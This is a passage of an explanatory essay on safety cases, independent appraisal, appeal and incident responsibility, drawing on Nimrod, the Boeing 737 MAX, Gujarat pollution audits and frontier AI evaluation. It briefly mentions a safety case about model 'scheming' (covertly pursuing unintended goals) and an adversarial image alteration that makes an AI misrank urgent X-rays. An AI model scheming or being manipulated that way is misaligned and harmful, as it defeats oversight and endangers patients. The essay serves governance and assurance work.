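# Independent challenge, appeal and incident responsibility in AI safety cases

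## Safety cases and the people who make, judge and answer for them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have recently begun to. The organisation that builds or runs a system usually writes its safety case, and also gains if the system goes into use. Other people therefore have to check the case, look for flaws in it, decide what to do based on it and, when something goes wrong, find out why.

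### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is a claim about an outcome, for example that the risk of a certain harm stays below a certain level. The evidence includes test results and expert reports. The argument is the explanation of why that evidence is relevant and sufficient. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who may use the system and with which safeguards. Readers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A list of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case, because it lacks an argument that those practices produce the claimed outcome.

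A safety case's scope includes how long it applies. In a sketch of a frontier AI case, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around a model. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

Scope is also easy to leave vague. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to set a threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that included all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They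 also wanted DeepMind to justify how long the case would stay valid and to explain what observed behaviour would end that validity. This mattered because DeepMind was working to give its models many of the capabilities whose absence the case relied on.

Safety cases come from British industry. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the nuclear sector adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators set goals and left operators to show how they met them, reasoning that detailed rules lag behind fast-changing industries. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence that safety cases work is lacking, and that they can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force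 lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

### An invented example: ranking chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank chest X-rays by urgency, so that radiologists read the most pressing ones first. The hospital, the manufacturer and all the figures here are invented. The danger is that the AI puts an urgent image far down the queue. The hospital's safety case looks like this:

- Claim: fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent images wait more than a day because of the ranking.
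- Evidence: the manufacturer ran the AI on 3,000 urgent test images and found no misses. A miss is an urgent image ranked so low that, at the hospital's normal workload, it would wait more than a day.
- Argument: the test images resemble those the hospital takes, and the real queue moves like the one in the test, so the AI will miss urgent images about as rarely in use as it did in the test.
- Scope: adult patients at this hospital, with the current software version and current staffing.
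- Period of validity: twelve months, or until the next software update if that comes sooner.

If a test on 3,000 images produces no misses, the true miss rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is p and the images are independent, the chance of getting through n images without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%; at any higher rate, the test would have found at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

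So the evidence only just supports the claim. A single miss would have moved the bound to about 1 in 630, and the claim would have failed. The rule also holds only if the test images are of the same kind as those the hospital will use and the trials are independent, which three X-rays of one patient would not be.

The same arithmetic limits how far testing can support more ambitious claims. In their frontier AI sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. Ruling out a risk that high from a clean operating record alone would take about 30 million system-years. They argue instead that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, so the quality of that reasoning matters far more than the number of clean tests.

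### Defeaters and residual doubt

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For the hospital, one might be that all 3,000 test images came from one make of scanner, while the hospital uses two.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that reviewers should attach a defeater to the exact point in the argument that it attacks. While the defeater stays open, that point and everything that rests on it, up to the main claim, count as unsupported, so nobody can treat the case as complete.

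The hospital might refute the scanner defeater with a second test in which the AI ranks images from both makes equally well. If the doubt is justified, the author has to change the case or the system, perhaps by narrowing the scope to one make of scanner. Bloomfield and colleagues also let the people in charge explicitly accept a flaw they judge insignificant enough. A residual doubt is a defeater that someone with the authority to do so has assessed, stated and accepted in this way.

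Accepting a residual doubt takes more care than it may seem to. Suppose the radiologists who assembled the test set overlooked a few faint but urgent abnormalities. The AI was then never tested on the images it was most likely to misplace. This doubt might be reasonable to accept in a case with a wide margin, but here one hidden miss is enough to defeat the claim, so the hospital would need more evidence first. Small doubts also add up, so whoever accepts them should see the full list.

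### One product, two safety cases

In England the X-ray system would need two safety cases, one owned by its manufacturer under the health IT standard DCB0129 and one owned by the hospital that deploys it under DCB0160. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a manufacturer can reuse one case for all its customers, but every deploying organisation has to assess the product in its own circumstances. On both sides, a clinical safety officer (a clinician trained in digital safety) carries out the assessment. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must share its report with the hospital, including any risk controls it leaves to the hospital.

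The manufacturer can answer for how well the AI ranks images, but not for how long they wait to be read, which depends on how many radiologists are on duty and what happens at weekends. The manufacturer may assume that someone reads to the end of the queue every day, while the hospital assumes that anything near the end can safely wait. Each safety case may look sound to whoever wrote it while a patient's urgent image near the end of the queue goes unread.

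Outside approval does not shift this ownership. NHS Digital's clinical safety group endorsed the safety work behind a technical guide for clinical decision-support software. *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*, also from NHS Digital, states that the endorsement transferred no risk to the group and that the manufacturer and the deploying organisation remained responsible for clinical risk management.

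Both standards remain in force in their 2018 versions, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official entry for DCB0160, still lists that standard as "active". NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the present duty on health and care bodies as one to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than the legal requirement Oskrochi and colleagues describe. The law has allowed a stronger duty to comply since July 2025, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use both powers. Its consultation on those revisions closed on 11 September 2026, and every focus group held beforehand listed AI governance among the gaps.

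Practice falls well short of the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 and learned of 14,747 deployments of digital health technology. Where the organisations supplied assurance data, about 17% of deployments had both safety cases and 70% had no documented assurance. No central body monitors compliance. In August 2026, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarised a follow-up analysis that found, on average, about one full-time clinical safety officer per organisation, usually someone with other duties as well. An organisation can name an owner for every case and still have nobody with time to do the work. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, argues that the standards are the right instrument but that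 organisations have reduced them to documents they complete to satisfy procurement.

### Eight jobs and who may hold them

Usually, a developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. That leaves open who hears a complaint about the decision and who acts if a patient is harmed. The table lists all the jobs, using the invented hospital as an example. The rules in the last column are recommendations, and no single standard contains them all.

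| Job | Task | In the hospital example | Combining it with other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Builds or runs the system, benefits from it and answers for its safety | The manufacturer for the product, the hospital for its use | May be author and incident owner; never appraiser or appeal panel |
| Author | Writes the case and gathers the evidence | A clinical safety officer at each organisation | May work for the owner; never appraises or decides on the same case |
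| Appraiser | Judges whether the case supports its conclusion | An outside reviewer | May also be challenger; may decide if independent of the owner |
| Challenger | Searches for reasons why the case may be wrong | A radiologist and a statistician from elsewhere | May also be appraiser; never author |
| Decision-maker | Allows, restricts or refuses use | The hospital's medical director | May work for the owner; never author or appeal panel |
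| Appeal panel | Reconsiders a disputed decision | People from outside the hospital | Nobody who took part in the decision or the work behind it |
| Incident owner | Sees that an incident is contained, reported and put right | The head of radiology | Usually works for the owner |
| Investigation lead | Establishes what happened and why | Someone from outside radiology | May be the incident owner for a minor incident; separate after serious harm |

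The strictest separation is between the owner's side and the appraiser, because an owner who judges its own case has a stake in the answer and is used to seeing the system in one way. Appraisal and challenge work well together in one role. The reviewers of DeepMind's case, for example, checked the logic of each step and looked for counter-examples.

The decision-maker can work for the system's owner, because somebody has to accept the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf, and an outside reviewer with no power over staffing or budgets is badly placed to do that. Frontier AI companies work this way. Under Microsoft's safety framework, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment after they receive the risk assessment and a recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company 75% for defining who owns each risk,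 and noted that the framework names only "Executive Officers or delegates". Internal decisions stay honest because the decision-maker has to read an appraisal and a challenge by people outside the project, and because someone can appeal. A regulator may both appraise and decide, since it does not own the system.

Even the smallest arrangement needs three separate parties: the owner's side, an independent appraiser, and people who had no part in the case or the decision and can hear an appeal or investigate serious harm. An appraiser who passed a case, or an appeal panel that let the system go ahead, should not lead the investigation into the case's failure, because their own judgment may have contributed to it.

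A safety case needs to name the people who make, judge and answer for it before an incident occurs. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) distinguishes role responsibility (the duties that come with a post) from causal, legal and moral responsibility. A radiologist who opens an urgent image two days late helps cause the delay, but may have had no duty to check the AI's ranking of images and no means of doing so. The paper also describes the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible, and some escape blame while others take it unfairly. A safety case that records each person's duties helps to prevent this, and after an accident a court may use the same record to trace where the risk was not controlled.

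### Safety and security

Safety means avoiding harm. Security means resisting deliberate attack. The two overlap, because an attack can injure people, but they call for different evidence.

The hospital's 3,000 images support a claim about X-rays that arrive in normal use. An attacker with access to the hospital's network could search for a small alteration that makes the AI rank a collapsed lung as routine, then apply it to every image they chose. The miss rate for those images could approach 100% while the safety test remained accurate for the others. Conversely, a security tester who spends a month failing to break into the system learns nothing about whether the AI recognises a collapsed lung in an unaltered image.

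Security software can cause harm even when no attacker is involved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems.

The hospital's safety case therefore rests on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the images or the software. Its author should state that assumption in the scope, and someone competent in security should judge it separately. The safety and security judgements can conflict. Suppose the manufacturer issues an urgent security patch. Installing it invalidates the safety case, which covers only the current software version, but waiting for new tests leaves a known weakness open. The decision-maker needs advice from both the safety appraiser and the security specialist to choose whether to use the patched ranking untested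 for a few days, leave the weakness open for a few days, or switch the ranking off until the tests are done.

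## Why the owner of a system should not be the one who judges it

An owner is a poor judge of its own safety case for three reasons. People who set out to support a claim notice evidence for it more readily than evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Delay costs the owner money. And people who have worked with a system for years stop noticing what they assume about it. Outsiders can have any of these problems too, and in two aviation disasters, judges who were separate from the owner also failed.

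### Bias, cost and familiarity

Whoever writes a safety case starts from the conclusion. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, the top box holds the claim that the system is safe, and the writer adds boxes beneath it until the claim has support. Haddon-Cave, an English judge who had led the inquiry into the loss of the RAF's Nimrod, warned in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that a case built this way can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its writers argue that a system is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. At the invented hospital, a writer with 3,000 test images and no misses has reached the desired conclusion and has little reason to keep looking. Someone whose job is to break the claim is more likely to ask whether all the images came from one make of scanner.

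This bias comes from the task of showing that a system is safe, so an outside consultant whom the owner hires to do that will have it too. A separate judge needs instructions to look for faults and the skill to find them. Haddon-Cave repeats a complaint by the safety engineer Tim Kelly that organisations too often lack people who can challenge a safety case's assumptions.

An accident can cost a company far more than a delay, so the owner has some financial reason to be careful. But the cost of delay is certain and falls on this year's budget, while the accident may never happen, or may happen after the managers who approved the system have moved on. An outside reviewer can have the opposite bias. A reviewer who loses nothing from delay, but whose reputation would suffer after an accident, can always ask for one more test while the hospital's urgent X-rays wait in an unsorted queue. This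 is a good reason to let outsiders judge the argument but leave the decision to someone who answers for harm from both accidents and delay. It also matters who pays the outsider, since a reviewer who depends on the owner's fees shares the owner's interest in a favourable answer.

People who know a system well find it hard to notice what they take for granted. Google DeepMind, for example, may have left "severe harm" undefined because its staff knew what they meant by it. Engineers who see a small leak every month can come to treat leaks as normal. A newcomer may ask why there is a leak at all, though one from the same industry may have learned to ignore such leaks too.

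### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. It also examined the safety case that should have identified this hazard.

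On paper, several organisations had checked the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 in three phases. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two, and the Ministry of Defence's project team for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The risk of fire around the hot duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It signed off the work, then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative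 to the critical meeting and later gave its approval without having read any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Familiarity with the Nimrod did much to weaken its safety case. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form-filling exercise. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because many of the safe years came before changes to the aircraft and its use. British Aerospace had added part of the hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF had used the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. The part of the ministry that supported the fleet was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that financial targets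 had taken priority over airworthiness.

QinetiQ had neither built nor flown the Nimrod, but it still failed as a check on the aircraft's safety case. It never clarified its role, and the ministry's team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with the food-safety plan of a butcher whose shop caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The plan made physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled and left out the bought-in products behind the outbreak. Environmental health officers, who had no stake in the business, inspected the butcher and missed these faults. A reviewer can be separate from the owner and still check nothing, so anyone relying on a review should ask which documents the reviewer read and what changed as a result.

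### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's staff had a more direct conflict of interest, because some of them judged the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may delegate parts of its certification work to a manufacturer's qualified employees, who are called "authorized representatives".

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, concluded that the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA could not act independently of the company. Several of them raised important safety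 matters inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In June 2016, Boeing engineers had foreseen that a bad sensor reading could set off MCAS and had questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly, but colleagues largely dismissed these concerns. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

Boeing surveyed the members of its delegated unit in November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, and more than 520 took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments, staff blamed workload, schedules and the confusion of their dual role. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but knowing how to report pressure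 does not remove it. The survey recorded what staff felt, so it cannot establish how often pressure changed a technical judgement.

FAA investigators had already found Boeing's representatives promoting the company's interests. A settlement that took effect in January 2016, ten months before Boeing ran its survey, barred the two most senior people in the delegated unit from advocating for Boeing, but that had not been enough.

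Moving every judgement to the regulator would not have removed the problem either, even though FAA staff were public employees whom Boeing did not pay. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, once over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the agency's aircraft certification service said too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

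### What US law and the regulator have changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which kept delegation but tried to protect the people who carry it out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the Act makes it unlawful to interfere with delegated staff's duties by putting undue pressure on them or assigning them work unrelated to certification.

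The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022), a notice in force for one year, turned this into procedures for every company with delegated powers:

- Conflicting duties count as interference even if nobody meant them as pressure.
- The company must ask all its delegated staff once a year, anonymously, about interference they have not reported.
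- It must pass each report of interference to the FAA within two business days and normally finish its own investigation within 30 days.
- Delegated staff may contact the FAA directly, for any purpose, and the company may not forbid it.
- Supervisors at makers of large aircraft face personal fines for interfering.

The right to contact the FAA matters most because warnings about the 737 MAX programme had stayed inside Boeing. The company still investigates complaints about itself first, but the FAA reviews any finding that no interference occurred and can reject it.

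The FAA has also withdrawn powers and later returned them. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality in both sets of weeks, and let Boeing issue all certificates for both types from 20 July 2026.

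Alternating weeks allow a comparison between an owner's judgement and an outsider's, but the result supports only a narrow conclusion. Boeing and the FAA certified different aircraft, so similar findings do not show that they would have agreed about the same one. The certificates also come at the end of production, when the design has already been approved. The faults in MCAS were in its design, so eight months of good production quality are little evidence that Boeing's staff could independently judge a new design.

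### The case for leaving judgement with the owner

Regulators around the world delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than officials do. The engineers who foresaw the trouble with MCAS worked for Boeing. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrod was based, knew most about how the RAF flew and maintained the aircraft. Nobody involved them in the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few of them knew it existed. An outside judge who works only from documents will miss much of what such people know.

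Outside help can also weaken an owner's sense that safety is its own job. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, a senior railway inspector told the public inquiry that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's Nimrod team had "outsourced its thinking". Both complaints are about outsourced writing, but outside judgement carries a similar danger. Reports may go unread if the project team expects the adviser to catch mistakes and the adviser assumes the project team has read them.

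People who write a safety case for a reviewer may also write it mainly to pass. Haddon-Cave described consultants who padded safety cases to justify their invoices, and auditors who checked that the process had been followed without asking whether the case was any good. He wanted short cases in plain language, written in-house with front-line staff, and he wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. According to the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and rejected the other four, including the new name.

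Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt objects that writing them harms researchers' thinking because it makes them argue that a model is safe. He would rather they gathered evidence about its risks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that safety cases in established industries do gather evidence about risk, from the first design decisions until the system's retirement.

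Feakins and colleagues criticize frontier AI safety cases for a different reason. They argue that most of the work on them concerns a finished model and treats it as safe because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices that engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. This answers Greenblatt's objection when developers build the safety case as they build the system. But Feakins and colleagues say the AI literature has paid little attention to doing so, so his objection still has some force against current practice.

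### Owners write, others judge

Most of these objections are about who writes the safety case and how. The owner should write it, because its staff know the system, can change the design and will have to keep the case up to date. If writing a case pushes its writers towards a favourable conclusion, as Greenblatt fears, that is a reason to have somebody else judge it.

Haddon-Cave came close to recommending this division of labour. He proposed an independent airworthiness authority alongside in-house risk cases, and the ministry set up the authority in April 2010. But he also wanted the regulator to own each risk case, which made the division less clear, because a regulator that owns a case has a stake in defending it.

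An outside reviewer still has to learn what the insiders know. At the hospital, a reviewer reading the safety case may not know that one radiologist covers two sites on Sundays. The reviewer should be able to question radiologists without their managers present, and the radiologists need protection if their answers are unwelcome. Reviewers should also see the safety case early, because the pressure to approve is greatest once the system is finished, when the owner has spent the money and changes are most expensive.

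Some AI safety researchers have suggested that reviewers read a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has already rejected risk cases, and that they were meant to replace safety cases. But the ministry turned down a recommendation to rename the existing document, so its decision is little evidence about the value of a second document by an author with the opposite task. A second document would at least counter the bias towards a favourable conclusion, though it would cost more and its author would need access to the same evidence.

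### Why responsibility stays with the owner

The owner controls the system every day, usually hears first when something goes wrong and can switch it off. A reviewer sees only the evidence available at the time of the review. If a hospital cuts its weekend staffing a month later, patients may wait longer for a diagnosis and the reviewer may never find out. The owner is therefore responsible for whether the system is safe, and the reviewer for reading the evidence competently and reporting honestly.

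In assigning blame for the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave criticised three managers at BAE, three members of the ministry's team and two people at QinetiQ. QinetiQ's failure to check the work did not excuse BAE for doing it badly or the ministry for accepting it.

If approval transferred responsibility, an owner would have less reason to make its system safe and more reason to get it approved. The easiest way to get approval might be to keep quiet about unresolved hazards, as BAE did in 2004. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took that as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed, but still held Boeing responsible for the design.

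## Choosing independent appraisers and settling their terms

An owner who needs an appraiser can turn to a colleague outside the project, a separate department, an outside organisation or a public body. The owner has less power over more distant appraisers, but they usually know less about the system. An appraiser's terms of work matter as much as their distance. An outside firm may be less free to criticise than a colleague outside the project if the owner chose it, pays it and can replace it next year.

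### Four degrees of distance

At the invented hospital, the nearest candidate is a radiologist who had no part in buying the AI or writing its safety case. She knows what happens to the queue on a Sunday and could start tomorrow. But she shares a manager with the people whose work she would be judging, and may soon need a favour from them.

A separate department, such as the hospital's quality department, is better protected. It has its own manager and budget, so the head of radiology cannot punish it for an unwelcome report. But its staff may know little about X-rays, and both departments answer to the same chief executive, who may already have announced a launch date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal auditors too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

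An outside firm or non-profit has its own management and has probably seen other owners' systems fail, but it has to learn about this owner's system from the documents and interviews the owner allows. A firm that writes a harsh report can lose a client, and a non-profit that takes no fees can still lose access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that free use of AI companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with those companies. It takes no other payment from them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

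A public body does not need the owner's money and may have the legal power to demand documents, but it still has to recruit people who understand the technology. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues say its US counterpart has substantially fewer resources. Public bodies also face other pressures, as when FAA managers overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour.

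Distance is worth more when a mistake would do more harm. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant, builds this into its rules. Engineers give each safety function one of four integrity levels. A level 1 function that operates only on demand must fail less than 1 time in 10, and a level 4 function less than 1 time in 10,000. The higher the level, the more independent the assessor has to be:

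| Integrity level | Minimum for a familiar design | Minimum for a new or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

Frontier AI models are new and complex, so the same reasoning supports using the more independent assessor wherever there is a choice, even though nobody assigns integrity levels to these models.

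An appraiser needs competence and influence as well as independence. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance called SR 11-7 on the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and measure risk. It asked banks to subject each model to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify the model's limitations and get it changed. This takes the right incentives, competence and enough influence that managers act on the findings. QinetiQ was independent enough to challenge the Nimrod's safety case but lacked the knowledge to do so. Boeing's delegated engineers knew enough, but they were too close to the company. Influence depends partly on who receives the report, since a junior project manager can ignore findings that a board would have to answer.

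### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested whether appraisers stay honest whoever pays them. It was run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, which required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported the readings to the regulator, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

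The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
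- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. Their skill and character were the same in both places, so the false readings came largely from the auditors' incentives.

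Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. It cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced most of the parts together. An AI company would have little reason to expect the same result if it paid its evaluators through a central fund but still chose them itself, and nobody repeated their tests.

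*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something closer to the Gujarat system. AI companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at the spending levels of the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

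Such a fund would leave the company in control of access. An auditor in Gujarat could measure emissions at the chimney, but an AI evaluator has access only to the models, records and staff that the developer makes available. Plants in Gujarat also cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on a bad reading, and an AI company that can ignore a bad report has less reason to change.

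Back-checks deter cheating best when each auditor does a lot of work. Suppose a checker repeats one reading in five, chosen at random. The probability that an auditor who falsifies k readings escapes detection is 0.8ᵏ, so the chance of getting caught is 89% for ten false readings but 49% for three. An evaluator who assesses three AI models a year could reasonably take that risk, so a checker would have to repeat more than a fifth of the work.

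AI evaluators can also mislead without reporting a false number, by running an easy test, running it too briefly, or testing a version of the model that few people use. Repeating the test would produce the same reassuring result. The X-ray system is closer to the Gujarat case, because a second radiologist can reread a sample of the images and count the misses. Several hospitals could pay into a fund that assigns reviewers at random.

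### A checklist of terms

The owner and the appraiser should settle the following terms in writing before work starts. The middle column gives recommended arrangements, and the last column gives signs that the owner has kept too much control.

| Term | What to aim for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A board committee or an outside fund chooses | The project team chooses |
| Payment | A fund, insurer or regulator pays; failing that, the owner pays a fixed fee agreed in advance | The fee or the next contract depends on the findings |
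| Dismissal | Only whoever made the appointment can end it, for reasons listed in the contract | The owner can stop the work when findings turn bad |
| Team | The appraiser picks its own people; the owner may object on grounds of security or conflict of interest | The owner approves every member |
| Access | The appraiser sees whatever the scope requires, chooses whom to interview and reports every refusal | The owner selects the documents and the staff |
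| Scope and methods | The appraiser can choose its tests and follow a problem into new areas | The owner fixes the questions and the tests |
| Time | The tests determine how long the work takes | The launch date determines it |
| Redaction | The owner may ask for cuts on listed grounds, and the appraiser explains how they affect the conclusions | The owner can cut a finding because it is unfavourable |
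| Publication | The appraiser publishes its conclusions by a set date, whatever they are | Publication needs the owner's consent |
| Other business | None of any significance; the parties disclose the rest | The owner is also the appraiser's customer or partner |

A ban on fees that depend on the result is the easiest term to agree on, but it is one of the weakest because the appraiser may still hope for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. AI evaluators may struggle to stay below that share because there are so few frontier developers to work for. They therefore recommend public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they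 audit.

An appraiser's other business with the company it audits can compromise its independence more than the audit fee does. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

The time allowed for an evaluation is easy to overlook in a contract. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit, but NPR reported that it then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The public knows about the shortfall only because the standard calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions.

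It is fair for an owner to read a draft, since the appraiser may have misunderstood something, but the owner may also use the review to soften the conclusions. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a recent case in which Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text. Readers of the summary cannot tell what Anthropic changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the company's responses on record and, where appropriate, including them in the final report, so that readers can see each objection and the auditor's answer.

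If the owner refuses access without a good reason, the appraiser should assume the missing material would have counted against the safety case. Otherwise, an owner gains by withholding its worst evidence. Financial auditors already work in a similar way.

### What kind of assessment to ask for

Appraisers with identical contracts may do very different work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, divides outside assessments into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

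In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work. For the X-ray system, a reviewer could run the same 3,000 images through the AI again (replication testing), ask whether those images are a fair test (methodology review), or follow the whole argument from the test results to the claim of safety (holistic review). Replication catches a miscount but not a badly chosen set of images. A holistic review can catch a gap in the reasoning, but it relies on documents that may not match what happens on the ward.

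In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses their own methods. They might collect new images from the hospital's second make of scanner, or try to trick the AI into misplacing a collapsed lung. This is the better way to find dangers the author didn't think of.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. If the hospital has no statistician and borrows one to design its test, its safety case may improve, but the statistician becomes a co-author of the case, so somebody else should appraise it. An owner who counts all three as "external assessment" can make a case look more independent than it is. The Frontier Model Forum also describes developers as deciding when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. Its members work this way today, but the arrangement leaves scope and timing with the owner.

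### How much confidence an audit gives

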